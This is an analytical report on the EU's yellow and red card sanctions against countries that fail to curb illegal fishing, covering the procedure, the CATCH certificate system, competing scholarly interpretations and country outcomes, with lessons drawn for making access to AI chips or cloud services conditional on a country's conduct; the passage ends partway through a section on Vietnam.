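# EU yellow and red cards against illegal fishing, and what they show about threats to withhold chips or cloud access

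## How the EU warns and bans fishing nations

The European Union warns countries that fail to curb illegal fishing and, if the warning does not work, stops importing the fish their vessels catch. The warning is called a yellow card and the ban a red card. Both rest on the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1005/2008* (2008), which has applied since 1 January 2010. Officials and traders mostly call it the IUU Regulation, for illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has so far issued cards to 28 countries and territories. People who want to withhold AI chips or cloud services from countries outside an AI agreement rely on a similar idea, that access to something valuable can depend on a government's conduct. That idea can be tested against the fishing scheme's record of more than fifteen years.

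### Duties at sea

A vessel fishes illegally when it fishes in a country's waters without permission or against its laws, or when it breaks rules that bind its flag state, the country where it is registered. Many of those rules come from regional fisheries bodies, treaty organisations whose members set catch limits and other rules for a sea area or for species such as tuna. Fishing is unreported when the crew hides the catch from a national authority or one of these bodies, or misreports it to them.

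The definition of IUU fishing in Article 2 of the regulation also includes unregulated fishing, which can occur without a country breaking any agreement. For example, it covers a vessel that fishes a tuna ground in ways the regional body forbids, even if the vessel's flag country never joined that body or agreed to its rules. The same applies to vessels with no nationality. The definition also covers areas and stocks for which no rules exist, if the fishing conflicts with a state's general responsibility under international law to conserve marine life. It therefore applies to countries that stayed outside an agreement as well as countries that cheat on one.

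Under Article 3, a vessel is presumed to have engaged in IUU fishing if, among other things, it has fished without a licence or in a closed season, used forbidden gear, disguised its markings, obstructed inspectors or resupplied a blacklisted vessel.

International law divides the job of preventing illegal fishing among four roles, and one country can hold all four. The flag state, where a vessel is registered, must control that vessel wherever it goes. On the high seas, beyond any country's waters, the flag state is generally the only one with authority over the vessel, so an owner who wants little supervision can register it in a country that provides little. The coastal state governs fishing in its own waters, up to 200 nautical miles from the shore. The port state can inspect foreign vessels that come in to land their catch. The market state, where the fish is sold, can refuse fish of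 doubtful origin. These duties come mainly from the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A 1993 agreement on high-seas vessels and a 1995 agreement on fish stocks that cross boundaries added detail.

In the recitals, which give the reasons for an EU law, the Council of the European Union said that some states' failure to carry out these duties was one of the main causes of IUU fishing. It also said that the EU, the world's largest importer of fishery products, checked foreign catches less thoroughly than those of its own fleet, which gave foreign operators a reason to sell illegal fish in Europe.

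### The catch certificate

Under Article 12, wild-caught sea fish may enter the EU only with a catch certificate, in which a public authority of the flag state confirms that the vessel caught the fish lawfully. The importer submits the certificate to the authorities of the receiving member state, normally at least three working days before the fish arrives. Those authorities check it, more closely where they see a risk, and can ask the flag state to confirm the details. The flag state then has 15 days to answer, which can be extended by another 15, while the fish is stored at the trader's expense. If the flag state doesn't answer in time, the member state refuses the consignment and may destroy the fish, or sell it and give the profit to charity.

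A flag state must send the Commission a notification before the EU will accept its certificates. The government uses it to certify that it has arrangements to control its vessels and enforce the rules, and to name the offices that can validate certificates. Without a notification, the country's vessels cannot sell wild-caught sea fish to the EU, even if the country has no card. The Commission can still give such a country a red card, but this would take away little trade.

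The scheme relies heavily on the flag state to vouch for a catch, but that government may be the same one that failed to supervise the vessel. A customs officer in Rotterdam has few ways to tell this from a properly stamped form. The cards address this problem by targeting the government rather than a single consignment. The regulation also lets the EU blacklist individual vessels and refuse their catch whatever flag they fly. For suspect consignments from particular vessels or countries, the Commission can publish an alert that has member states go back and verify them.

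### From quiet talks to a yellow card

A case usually starts in private. Commission officials question a government, study its laws and vessel records, and visit to see how its fisheries authority works. Article 20 provides for these on-the-spot audits as part of cooperation over catch certificates. No article deals specifically with the informal talks, which the Commission holds as a matter of practice. Governments that satisfy the Commission at this stage don't receive a card, so they aren't included in the public count of cases.

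If the talks fail, the Commission turns to Article 31 and judges whether the country is neglecting its duties under international law, as a flag, port, coastal or market state, to act against IUU fishing. It looks mainly at what the government has done about recurrent IUU fishing by its vessels or nationals, or in its waters and ports, and about IUU fish reaching its market. A country with hardly any vessels can therefore still fail the test as a port or market state.

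The Commission must also consider whether the government responds to requests to investigate, how serious and long-standing the problem is, and whether penalties are heavy enough to deprive offenders of their gains. One possible benchmark is the 2008 text's requirement that EU member states set maximum fines of at least five times the value of the catch, and eight times for a repeat offence within five years. The Commission also considers whether the country has ratified the Law of the Sea Convention and the agreements of 1993 and 1995, and whether it belongs to the relevant regional fisheries bodies or at least applies their rules.

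Article 31 does not weight these factors or set a threshold. Under it, the Commission "may" identify a country that fails. The Commission therefore has considerable discretion, and its legal reasoning has drawn criticism.

Poorer countries are not exempt, but the Commission must take into account their authorities' existing capacity, especially the difficulty of monitoring vessels at sea, which requires patrol boats, satellite tracking and trained inspectors. The rules do not define how much leniency this should lead to. The chapter on non-cooperating countries also does not oblige the EU to pay for the improvements it asks for. The EU funds technical help separately, including training and advice from its inspection body, the European Fisheries Control Agency, and regional programmes in West Africa, the Indian Ocean and the Pacific.

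The word "card" appears nowhere in the regulation. What Article 32 provides for is a notification that the Commission may identify the country as non-cooperating, and the Commission takes this step on its own authority. Under the article as the Council of the European Union adopted it, the notification must contain:

- the reasons, with all available supporting evidence;
- the consequences that would follow from identification;
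- an invitation to reply in writing, either to refute the evidence or to offer a plan of action;
- a reminder that the country may ask for more information or supply its own.

The warning comes with a request to stop the illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing in question and prevent any more. The country must have "adequate time" to answer and "a reasonable time" to fix the problem, but the regulation sets no specific length for either. It also has no article on how a warning ends. In practice, the Commission closes the case itself once it is satisfied.

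A yellow card does not formally restrict trade. The country's certificates remain valid, its vessels may still land fish in EU ports, and the warning does not oblige member states to verify its consignments. Member states can still choose to check its certificates more closely, because the regulation lets them carry out any verification they think necessary. Importers may also decide to avoid suppliers at risk of a ban. If a yellow card reduces a country's exports, it does so through these choices. The Commission publishes its warnings, which allows buyers to react, although the regulation requires it to publish only the later list of non-cooperating countries.

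### The red card, the list and the way off it

If the Commission concludes that the government has done too little, it issues a red card, identifying the country as non-cooperating. Unlike the earlier warning, this decision has to go through a committee of member-state representatives. Under Article 18, national authorities must then refuse fish that arrives with a certificate validated by the red-carded country.

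Listing a country is a separate decision from identifying it, and is made by the Council, which consists of ministers from the member states. The Council adds the country to a public list of non-cooperating countries on a proposal from the Commission, by qualified majority (a vote that takes account of population as well as the number of states). According to the recitals, the Council makes this decision because it is responsible for trade measures against other states and wanted to keep control of this one. The European Commission's *Illegal fishing*, a summary for the public, presents identification, listing and the ban as a single event. The distinction matters to a country under threat because its fish exports to the EU can stop some time before the ministers vote.

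Listing confirms the import ban and triggers the other measures in Article 38. EU businesses may no longer buy fishing vessels that fly the country's flag. EU owners may not transfer their vessels to its register, export vessels to it or charter them out to it. EU vessels may not fish jointly with the country's vessels or use its fishing rights under private deals. The Commission may not negotiate a new fisheries agreement with the country, and must propose ending any existing one that allows termination on these grounds. These measures could cost a country more than the import ban if it exports little fish but earns money by registering foreign vessels or selling access to its waters.

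A listing does not expire by itself. To come off the list, a country must show that it has corrected the situation that put it there. The Council decides, again by qualified majority on a proposal from the Commission, and must consider whether the country has taken concrete measures capable of lasting improvement, so a new law alone might not be enough.

The Commission can act faster when a country's measures undermine those of a regional fisheries body. It can then impose emergency measures immediately, for up to six months, and extend them for up to six more. These may include closing EU ports to the country's vessels. Any member state concerned can refer the matter to the Council within ten working days, and the Council then has a month to decide otherwise.

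### What the ban covers

The ban applies to all fish caught by vessels flying the red-carded country's flag, whatever the port of export or the nationality of the company selling the fish. If those vessels send their catch to a factory in a neighbouring state, the EU still refuses the product, because the factory has to supply the original catch certificate, which comes from the red-carded country.

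A cannery in a red-carded country can still sell tinned tuna to the EU if it buys the fish from another country's vessels. It needs valid certificates from the vessels' flag state and a processing statement endorsed by its own country's authorities. If a country has a large processing industry and a small fleet, a red card may leave most of its seafood exports legally unaffected.

Farmed fish and shellfish mostly fall outside the scheme. Annex I of the 2008 text excludes aquaculture products raised from fry or larvae, including farmed shrimp. It also excludes freshwater fish, ornamental fish, mussels, live oysters and several kinds of scallop. Fishmeal is not covered either, because the regulation defines fishery products by customs code and fishmeal's code is outside the range. A shrimp farm in a red-carded country could therefore keep exporting to the EU even if it fed its shrimp on fishmeal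 from the country's own trawlers.

If the Commission's complaint concerns a single stock or species, the EU may limit the import ban to that stock or species. A red card does not affect the country's other exports to the EU or its fleet's sales elsewhere.

### CATCH, the digital certificate system

For most of the scheme's life, the catch certificate was a paper document. A processor who used one catch for several consignments could attach a copy of the certificate to each, and an officer in one port could not easily see how much fish had already come in through another on the same certificate. In 2023 the EU legislated for a common database, CATCH, in *Regulation (EU) 2023/2842* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2023). According to *EU IUU Regulation* (Swiderek, 2023), a presentation by a Commission official, the Commission had proposed targeted changes, chiefly to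 make CATCH mandatory, rather than a comprehensive revision of the IUU rules. The sequence of warning, identification and listing still dates from 2008.

EU importers and national authorities have had to use the CATCH system since 10 January 2026. It is optional for exporters and authorities outside the EU. The European Commission expects CATCH to detect fraudulent certificates and prevent one certificate from being reused for several consignments, and describes it as a complement to the cards. If it works, the Commission should also have better evidence of which flag states are validating certificates they should refuse.

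The CATCH system had problems from the start. In January China Daily, relaying the Financial Times, reported that an importer had dozens of containers stuck at Rotterdam, where the system was clearing only about half of the consignments. Staff had to type in hundreds of entries, and the system capped uploads at two megabytes, although some certificates ran to 80 pages. Complaints continued into the summer. The Market Advisory Council, which advises the Commission on the seafood trade, listed manual copying, clearance delays and differences in practice between member states in its *Recommendations for the operational stabilisation and strategic alignment of CATCH*. Some national governments were also critical, according to SeafoodSource's *Market Advisory Council lists challenges in EU CATCH rollout*.

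American exporters also objected to the EU's certificate rules. NOAA Fisheries, the US fisheries agency, had told them that a new, more detailed certificate would replace the simplified one the EU had previously accepted from the United States. Industry groups said the new requirements came close to a ban on many Alaskan products, and in Perishable News' *EU CATCH Rules Changes Risk Cutting Off EU from Alaska Seafood* (2026) they called for an extension of a grace period due to end on 10 July. The EU agreed the day before the deadline, extending the flexibilities for US certificates to 30 November (Ohlemeier, 2026, *National Fisheries Institute Applauds Extension of EU Catch Certificate Flexibilities*).

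In early December 2026, CATCH is mandatory but still in its transitional phase. World Fishing's news page on the system, *CATCH*, reported on 4 December that the Commission had extended the transitional arrangements, and that the trade association Seafood Europe welcomed the delay but wanted lasting changes. A Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), *歐盟數位水產認證引反彈 暫緩實施獲水產業者肯定*, gives no new end date. It includes the association's warning about blocked raw materials and higher prices for European consumers, and an American industry claim that full enforcement would threaten Alaskan exports to Europe worth more than €926 million a year. These are interested parties, and the figure is the value of the whole trade, not a forecast of losses. Still, the Commission has now softened the rules more than once for suppliers that nobody accuses of being rogue fishing nations, which suggests that Europe's need for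 imported fish limits what it can insist on at the border.

### One market acting alone

The cards are a form of recruitment pressure, meaning a penalty on outsiders that is supposed to make them join an agreement or meet its standards. The EU uses them mostly to get countries to meet standards. It asks a carded country's government to carry out duties that, on the EU's reading, international law already places on it, rather than to join an agreement of the EU's own. Joining a treaty or a regional fisheries body helps a country's case under Article 31, but a government that has joined all of them can still get a red card if it enforces none of the rules.

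The duties are international, but the EU imposes the penalty itself. Under the regulation, no outside body has to authorise a card or hear an appeal against one. The Commission collects the evidence, issues the warning and judges the reply, and the member states are involved only in the red card and the listing. The warning has force because the European market is large, but that force varies greatly between countries. A government whose fleet sells most of its catch to Europe has a strong reason to comply, while one whose fleet sells nothing there can ignore the same warning without losing any fish exports.

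## Three readings of the record

Many governments rewrote their fishing laws after the Commission warned them. Researchers and campaigners mostly accept this, but they disagree about why those governments acted and whether the result justified the burden it imposed. On the market-access view, governments that persuasion had not moved acted because they might lose a large market. On the guidance view, the threat gets a government's attention, but expert advice, inspections and a shared goal produce the reform. On the coercion view, a powerful buyer dictates hurried laws, and the burden falls on fishers and weaker states. Few writers hold any of these views without qualification.

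### The market-access view

The first argument for this view is that gentler methods failed. In 2001 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a voluntary international plan of action against IUU fishing. Kadfak and Antonova (2021), in *Sustainable Networks*, note that the FAO had little power over markets or enforcement and could not get countries to comply. Policing at sea also had limits, because patrols and tracking are expensive and require several countries to coordinate.

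A trade measure changes incentives. Owners have less reason to fish illegally if they can't sell the catch at a profit. Since a red card covers the whole fleet, law-abiding exporters also have a reason to press their government to act.

The EU cards had a precedent in the mid-1990s, when ICCAT, the regional body for Atlantic tuna fisheries, adopted restrictions on bluefin tuna from Belize, Honduras and Panama, which its members then put into their own law. Kadfak, Barclay and Song report in *EU Trade-Related Measures against Illegal Fishing* (2023) that tuna exports from countries under such bans fell sharply, and that members lifted the bans as governments began to cooperate. But in that case several large markets closed at nearly the same time, whereas the EU acts alone.

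The environmental groups Environmental Justice Foundation, Oceana, The Nature Conservancy, The Pew Charitable Trusts and WWF make the case for the cards in *Driving Improvements in Fisheries Governance Globally* (2022). They studied Belize, Guinea, Solomon Islands and Thailand through documents and interviews, and concluded that the cards had "catalysed change" in all four, even where some reforms were already under way. Each government had started to change its laws within a year of the warning. If a government moves only after the formal warning, the warning seems to have added something that the earlier informal talks lacked.

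The coalition also thinks the threat works because it is simple. A cabinet can understand the risk of losing a market without studying fisheries law. Belize's prime minister, for example, said the government was ready to give up the country's ship registry if that was necessary to keep exporting. The five groups want other large importers to adopt cards or similar measures, partly because fish that Europe refuses can be sold elsewhere.

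These groups campaign for strong EU action and set out to highlight cases of improvement, so the four countries they cover can't show how often a card fails. They also warn that the EU deserves more credit for some changes than for others. Some of their findings support the guidance view. Officials in Belize and Thailand told the interviewers that damage to their country's reputation mattered more than economic loss, and the coalition calls dialogue, training and technical support "fundamental" to the scheme's success.

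### The guidance view

Naiki and Rakpong (2022), in *EU–Third Country Dialogue on IUU Fishing*, accept that EU market power matters but argue that it cannot explain the reforms by itself. They contrast the cards with the "Brussels Effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for companies around the world adopting EU rules to sell in Europe. That effect works mainly through companies and often leaves other countries' laws unchanged. The cards target those laws, so a company's proof that its own tuna is legal does not protect its country from a warning.

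The argument rests on two facts. First, some carded countries sold no fish to the EU. Of the 27 that had received yellow cards when Naiki and Rakpong wrote, ten had never sent the EU the notification required for such sales. Others did not meet EU hygiene standards. Second, countries that did export to the EU could often find other buyers, because world demand for seafood had grown.

Second, governments could have reformed at any time after the EU adopted the regulation in 2008, but according to Naiki and Rakpong they waited until they received a card. Companies often adapt to new EU rules in advance to protect their profits, but governments have no such direct motive. The two scholars therefore conclude that the EU must have used something besides its market.

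They identify three other powers in the Thai case:

- **Expertise:** Commission officials recommended specific changes to the law and to the way Thailand tracked vessels and catches.
- **Monitoring:** the officials returned to check at the ports whether Thailand was introducing the new systems.
- **Agenda-setting:** the EU brought the treatment of workers on fishing boats into the talks, although the regulation does not mention it, and this increased the pressure for reform.

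Advice of this kind works best when both sides want the same thing. Naiki and Rakpong think the EU and Thailand did, because Thailand didn't dispute the Commission's legal reasoning and its officials wanted the country to become a model for others. Chatchai Sarikulya, writing on the Thai government's behalf in The Parliament Magazine, likewise described the fight against illegal fishing as a commitment Thailand was reciprocating. But a government that hopes to keep selling fish to Europe has good reason to say it shares the EU's goal, whatever it thinks privately.

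On this account, a red card is a failure for the EU as well as a punishment for the country. Europe depends on imported seafood and gains nothing from a ban in itself. It wants reform, and the best time to get it is while the yellow card is in force.

Neither fact settles the matter. The Commission warned countries that sold the EU no fish, which shows that it does not always rely on trade, but not that those countries reformed. Naiki and Rakpong conclude that a yellow card triggers legal reform when a country "still has export interests", which gives considerable support to the market-access view. As for the delay, a government that feared only for its exports might also wait until a yellow card named its country, because a general regulation singles out no one. By Naiki and Rakpong's own account, Thailand hurried to prepare a new fisheries law even before its card, once officials expected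 one.

The guidance view better explains what the reforms contained. Fear of a ban can make a minister want to satisfy the Commission, but the ministry still needs to know how to track thousands of boats. But outsiders can't easily judge how good the advice was, because the Commission's recommendations to each country are confidential.

### The coercion view

The critics share a complaint about power, but they disagree about what the EU did wrong and what should replace it.

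*A pitfall for sustainable fisheries development*, an opinion piece in Baird Maritime, presents a Thai industry case against the EU's policy. It argues that Thailand's military government turned the Commission's guidance into law without assessing the effects or properly consulting the people who would have to obey it. According to the piece, heavy fines and unfair clauses then kept thousands of vessels in port and harmed the businesses that depended on them. It also accuses the EU of interfering in Thailand's internal affairs, citing a September 2024 letter in which the EU reportedly said Thailand must not amend its main fisheries law. It suggests that the policy may really be a trade barrier, and calls for cooperation based on the FAO's measures instead of the EU's regulation.

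The charge of selective treatment rests on a world index of IUU fishing. In 2023 China, Russia and India were among the five worst performers, while Spain, an EU member, ranked 21st worst and Thailand 105th. The comparison with China gives the charge some support. Thailand's rank doesn't show that its 2015 yellow card was unfair, because the Commission had lifted the card four years before the ranking, and the good score could even be a result of the reform.

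The academic critics are less hostile to the rules themselves. In their book, Kadfak and colleagues draw on research into policy diffusion, the spread of policies between countries. This research distinguishes four routes:

- coercion by a stronger state or organisation;
- competition for trade or investment;
- learning from results elsewhere;
- emulation of what others consider proper.

They classify Thailand as a case of coercion, but not of simple obedience, because the government also presented itself as a willing partner and promoted the same policy to its neighbours.

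Kadfak and colleagues object that boat owners, workers and most non-governmental organisations had no part in the talks between the two governments, and that a military government could impose the outcome quickly. An adviser to the national fisheries association recalled an official telling vessel owners that they had been invited "to listen, not to speak". The researchers doubt that rules made this way will last, because the people who must follow them may not see them as legitimate. Yet most of the migrant fish workers they interviewed reported improvements, including safer trips and regular pay, so a reform imposed on boat owners could still protect their crews.

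Kadfak and colleagues also say that the EU has given no cards to China or to wealthy industrial countries. The point about China is important, but the wider claim is too strong, because their own list of carded countries includes South Korea and Taiwan. Small island developing states made up 41% of the list at the start of 2023. Fish averages 7% of these states' exports, so a closed market can hurt them more than it would hurt a large, diversified economy. The book also warns that if more importers introduce their own certificate schemes, poorer exporters will have to complete several sets of paperwork. This is a drawback of the wider use of trade measures that the environmental groups recommend.

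Other work by Alin Kadfak, the book's lead author, makes different claims. Kadfak and Antonova describe the EU as combining market pressure with partnership and "socialisation", in which repeated dialogue brings officials to share the EU's norms. They report that people at times criticised the EU's approach in Thailand as too directive, a milder criticism than calling the whole process coercive. Kadfak and S. Linke (2021) attributed the Thai reform to concern for labour rights as well as fish stocks. The industry critic, by contrast, wants to keep labour questions out of the fishing talks.

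Kadfak, Marschke and Tong (2025) studied Vietnam, which received a yellow card in 2017, and found a significant mismatch between the new rules and the way people fish. They examine how much of the burden of making the policy work falls on fishers and local officials. They borrow the phrase "greening empire" to question how the EU extends its environmental rules into poorer countries with a colonial past. They still call the policy a promising set of tools, so their criticism is mainly about how it operates and for whom.

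### The points in dispute

Supporters of the market-access view and the harshest critics largely agree that the threat caused the reforms, but they differ over whether to welcome them. The guidance view gives the threat a smaller role, as the start of a process that might have achieved little without advice and inspection. Governments may also have wanted to improve their standing at home, or officials may have already planned the reforms, so a law passed soon after a card is only suggestive evidence that the threat worked. It helps more to compare a government's actions before and after the warning, and to look at carded countries that did not reform.

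**Lost sales or reputation.** All three camps report concern about reputation. Kadfak and colleagues found that Thai officials and large seafood companies worried about the country's image as much as about a red card. For a company, this worry can be a fear of losing sales outside Europe, if American or Japanese buyers come to distrust its fish. But a government may dislike being named as irresponsible even if it exports no fish. Trade figures can help separate these motives, as can the behaviour of carded countries that had no European sales to lose.

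**Whether reform lasted and changed practice.** The coalition finds the clearest effect in legislation. It also reports better enforcement, but based on less data, and acknowledges that Panama and Ghana each received a second yellow card after the Commission had lifted the first. In Thailand, Kadfak and colleagues observed that inspections continued after the card was lifted but had mostly become document checks. A country can therefore pass the reforms and still enforce them poorly in its ports.

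**Whether the standard was already binding.** The legal scholar B. Cooreman, whom Naiki and Rakpong quote, argues that the EU only makes countries carry out obligations they already have. Naiki and Rakpong reply that carded countries have joined different treaties, that the Commission also relies on the FAO's voluntary plan, and that some of the Commission's interpretations are open to challenge. If Cooreman is right, the record shows that a market can help enforce existing obligations, which is easier to defend than imposing new ones and perhaps easier to achieve. If the EU demanded more than countries already owed, the cards are better evidence of what pressure can do to countries that never agreed to the rules.

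### What each view implies for chips

Conditional access means supplying AI chips or cloud services only to countries that meet stated conditions. If the market-access view is right, a threat to withhold them would work best on a government that needs them and has no other supplier. Such a government might give in at the warning stage. A government that could buy elsewhere would have less reason to give in, so the suppliers should act together and keep their demands simple.

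On the guidance view, the same threat would get officials to negotiate, but the outcome would depend on what the suppliers then offered. The suppliers would need specialists who could advise on rules for AI and inspectors who could check whether a country applied them. The government would also have to partly share the aim. If it thought the agreement existed to protect foreign companies, it might delay or make token changes. Actually cutting off supplies would mean the policy had failed.

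People who see the cards as coercion would expect countries that depend on foreign chips or cloud access to pass laws quickly, while local companies and researchers paid for compliance and had little say in the rules. Inspections might shrink to paperwork once supplies were secure. They would also expect suppliers to go easy on the most powerful countries, as the Commission has done with China, even if those countries' AI projects were the most dangerous.

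## What became of the 28 countries and territories warned

The EU lifted most of the cards that the Commission issued in the scheme's early years, but only one of those issued since 2016. In November 2025, the European Commission's table of decisions listed 30 yellow cards for 28 countries and territories, because Ghana and Panama each received two. The Commission withdrew 14 of the 30 without issuing a red card. Another eight led to red cards, three of which the EU later lifted, and the remaining eight yellow cards were still open.

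| Outcome by November 2025 | Cards | Countries and territories |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow card lifted, no red card | 14 | Philippines (10 months), Papua New Guinea (16), South Korea (17), Fiji, Ghana's first card, Panama's first card, Togo and Vanuatu (23 each), Solomon Islands (26), Curaçao (39), Tuvalu (43), Taiwan (44), Thailand (45), Kiribati (56) |
| Red card, later lifted | 3 | Belize (25 months), Sri Lanka (43), Guinea (47) |
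| Red card still in force | 5 | Cambodia (since 2013), Comoros and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines (2017), Cameroon and Trinidad and Tobago (2023) |
| Yellow card still open | 8 | Saint Kitts and Nevis (since 2014), Sierra Leone (2016), Liberia and Vietnam (2017), Ecuador and Panama (2019), Ghana (2021), Senegal (2024) |

The table counts the months from the yellow card until the EU lifted it or took the country off its list. For the 14 warnings that never turned red, the median wait was about 23 months. This median makes the process look faster than it is because it excludes every case that went badly. Of the 29 cards issued at least four years before November 2025, the EU lifted 16 within four years.

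The Commission also decides for itself when to lift a card, so a lifted card shows that it was satisfied with a government, not necessarily that illegal fishing fell. It holds private talks with governments before issuing a card. By 2020 the EU had discussed illegal fishing with more than 60 countries, according to Environmental Justice Foundation, Oceana, The Nature Conservancy, The Pew Charitable Trusts and WWF, and fewer than half of them had received a card. Some of the others presumably reformed to avoid one. If so, the public record understates what the threat achieved, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

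### A break after 2015

The Commission issued 20 yellow cards between November 2012 and October 2015. The EU lifted 16 of them, each within four years. Of the other four countries, Cambodia, Comoros and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines still have red cards, and Saint Kitts and Nevis still has its yellow card.

The Commission has issued ten cards since then and lifted one, Kiribati's. It withdrew that card on 4 December 2020, more than four years after issuing it, as reported in Agence Europe's *EU lifts Kiribati's yellow card following its efforts to fight illegal fishing*. Senegal's card dates from May 2024, so it is too early to judge. The other nine, including Kiribati's, date from before July 2021, and the EU lifted none of them within four years. The gap between 16 out of 20 and none out of nine is too wide to attribute to chance. The Commission's table shows no card of either colour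 lifted after Kiribati's.

The slowdown started before 2016, though. Nine of the cards the Commission issued up to June 2014 ended without a ban, after a median of 23 months, compared with a median of 44 months for the five later cards that ended without one. Practice therefore seems to have changed gradually, and the end of 2015 is only a convenient cutoff.

Red cards became rarer too. The Commission warned its first eight countries in November 2012 and had decided on all of them within 23 months. Belize, Cambodia and Guinea received red cards after exactly a year, and Sri Lanka after almost two. The Commission cleared the other four, Fiji, Panama, Togo and Vanuatu, in the same month that it gave Sri Lanka its red card. It issued no red cards between May 2017 and January 2023. Trinidad and Tobago had a yellow card for more than seven years before it received a red one in September 2023.

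In all eight cases, the Council added a country to its list within four months of the red card. The three countries that later came off the list did so between 13 and 35 months after the red card. Guinea was the last to come off, in October 2016.

### Reforms in Belize, Guinea and Solomon Islands

The dates don't show what governments did to satisfy the Commission. The coalition of environmental groups tried to find out for four countries whose cards the EU had lifted: Belize, Guinea, Solomon Islands and Thailand. It wanted countries from different regions that mattered as coastal states as well as flag states. Its researchers read laws, vessel lists and the compliance reports of regional fisheries bodies. They also interviewed academics, fishing companies, national officials, campaigners and regional experts.

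They then looked for changes in legislation, enforcement, and the prevalence of illegal fishing. For legislation, they recorded new laws and the international agreements each country had joined. For enforcement, they looked at inspections, fines, monitoring equipment and staff, and compliance with regional bodies. Because nobody can observe the prevalence of illegal fishing directly, they used the number of vessels flying the country's flag, the number on regional blacklists, and whether the US fisheries agency had named the country in its reports to Congress.

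**Belize** changed most visibly. Before its yellow card, a private company ran the ship registry, and foreign owners could fly the Belizean flag with little supervision. A Panamanian law firm and an investment company in the British Virgin Islands owned the company. In 2013, between the yellow and red cards, the government took the registry back and put it under the finance ministry. That year it also replaced its 2003 law on high-seas fishing with a stricter one, made vessel tracking compulsory and set up a unit to supervise the fleet. New rules in 2014 allowed fines of up to US$3 million for serious violations.

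The coalition attributes the takeover of the registry to the card, and the prime minister's statement that he would give up the registry to protect exports supports this. But the card was probably not the only reason, because the government also took control of Belize's registry of offshore companies at that time, which had nothing to do with fishing.

Belize passed new laws but still received a red card in November 2013. The Commission noted that the number of Belizean vessels on regional blacklists had risen from six to eight since the warning, and that Belize was still not following regional bodies' reporting rules. The Council delisted the country 13 months later.

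According to the coalition's interviews, Belize's high-seas fishing fleet shrank from 96 vessels in 2013 to 21 in 2020. No vessel flying its flag seems to have been added to a regional blacklist since the card. In 2018 Belize removed from its registry the Damanzaihao, the world's largest fish factory ship, which Peru was investigating for illegal fishing. However, the fleet shrank quickly around the time of the takeover because vessels changed flags. An owner who moves to a laxer registry can carry on as before, so the smaller fleet shows that Belize stopped protecting some vessels, but not that those vessels stopped fishing illegally.

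Belize's record at ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna body, is mixed. ICCAT recorded three kinds of breach in most years from 2012 to 2015, none in 2016 and 2017, and two kinds in 2018 and 2019.

**Guinea** had a different problem, because much of the illegal fishing was in its own waters. Observers in a 2001 aerial survey spotted 2,313 vessels there, and about 60% were committing offences. The government took its main measures after the red card of November 2013. In 2014 and 2015 it issued four decrees that set up air patrols, required satellite tracking, regulated landings and transfers of fish between vessels, and set penalties. It also revised its fisheries law in 2015.

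Enforcement followed, if slowly. Guinea's patrol vessels spent 123 days at sea in 2018 and 180 in 2019, against a recommended minimum of 220. In 2018 it imposed a fine of €500,000 on one Chinese-owned vessel for fishing without a valid licence. This was a marked change for a country where the average fine for forging documents or vessel markings had been about US$30,000, roughly a tenth of the average in Sierra Leone. (Sierra Leone received a yellow card of its own in 2016 and still has it, so heavy fines alone don't satisfy the Commission.)

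ICCAT recorded failures by Guinea on statistics, conservation measures and catch limits in every year from 2009 to 2019, including the three years after the Council delisted the country. The coalition suggests that Guinea lacked the means to collect the data. That may well be right, in which case the EU lifted its red card before Guinea could do one of the basic jobs of a flag state.

**Solomon Islands** received a yellow card in December 2014, although the EU had no evidence of illegal fishing by vessels flying the country's flag. The Commission objected to weak laws and poor records of where tuna came from. The government adopted a new fisheries act in 2015 and more than doubled its number of fisheries officers in 2016. It now inspects all tuna vessels when they land their catch. People in government and industry told the coalition that the extra staff were largely a result of the card.

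Other improvements had begun earlier. By 2012 or 2013, observers already covered the whole fleet of purse seiners, which catch tuna in large encircling nets. The coalition thinks the national plan against IUU fishing, dated 2014, was probably under way before the card arrived that December. The system for tracing tuna came largely from Papua New Guinea, a neighbour that had its own yellow card from June 2014 to October 2015. When the coalition wrote, observers still covered less than 10% of the fleet of longliners, which catch tuna with baited hooks.

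The coalition's evidence is weakest on illegal fishing itself. Its measures of prevalence could hardly have shown an improvement outside Belize:

- Solomon Islands and Thailand had no vessels on regional blacklists to begin with.
- Guinea's two blacklisted vessels had joined the list in 2007 and 2008, years before the warning.
- The US agency had not named Guinea, Solomon Islands or Thailand before their cards either.
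- The coalition could not find out how many vessels flew Guinea's flag before or after the card.

The study also has no comparison group, so its four cases can't show how much Belize or Guinea would have done without a card. It is best read as an account of how a successful card can work.

### Two quick clearances and a lasting ban

The Commission lifted the Philippines' card after ten months, faster than any other, and South Korea's after 17. It cleared both countries in April 2015, on the day it warned Thailand. The coalition attributes the clearances to reforms of the two countries' laws and control systems.

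The Greens in the European Parliament disagreed about Korea, saying in a press release headed *Korea let off hook despite ongoing concerns* that trade policy had trumped the fight against illegal fishing. Their suspicion is plausible because Article 31 gives the Commission so much discretion and Korea is a major trading partner. But the charge comes from political opponents of the decision, and the Commission has not had to warn Korea again. If trade interests did help Korea, one of the quickest successes in the tally was partly due to diplomacy.

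Cambodia, Belize and Guinea all received yellow cards in November 2012 and red cards in November 2013, and the Council listed them in March 2014. Belize came off the list by the end of that year and Guinea in 2016. Cambodia was still listed in November 2025, 12 years after its red card.

Belize, Guinea and Cambodia came under pressure at the same times, so the card alone can't explain why Belize and Guinea got off the list and Cambodia didn't. The governments must have differed in what they stood to lose, what they were able to do, or how much they cared. On the market-access view, the difference should show up in their fish sales to Europe. Supporters of the guidance view would look first at whether each government and the EU kept talking.

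### Vietnam, Ghana and Panama

Vietnam received its yellow card in October 2017 and has spent nine years trying to get it removed. Its leaders seem to have taken the warning seriously. In July 2026 a deputy prime minister, Ho Quoc Dung, chaired the 35th meeting of the national steering committee on illegal fishing (Lecourrier.vn, *Pêche INN : de nouveaux efforts*, 2026). In August he signed an action plan to address the recommendations from the Commission's fifth inspection (Lecourrier.vn, *Pêche INN : le Vietnam adopte un plan d'action*, 2026). In October he told officials to treat removing the card as a particularly important political task through the end of the year (Tuoi Tre News, *Vietnam targets EC's IUU fishing 'yellow card' removal as top political priority*, 2026).

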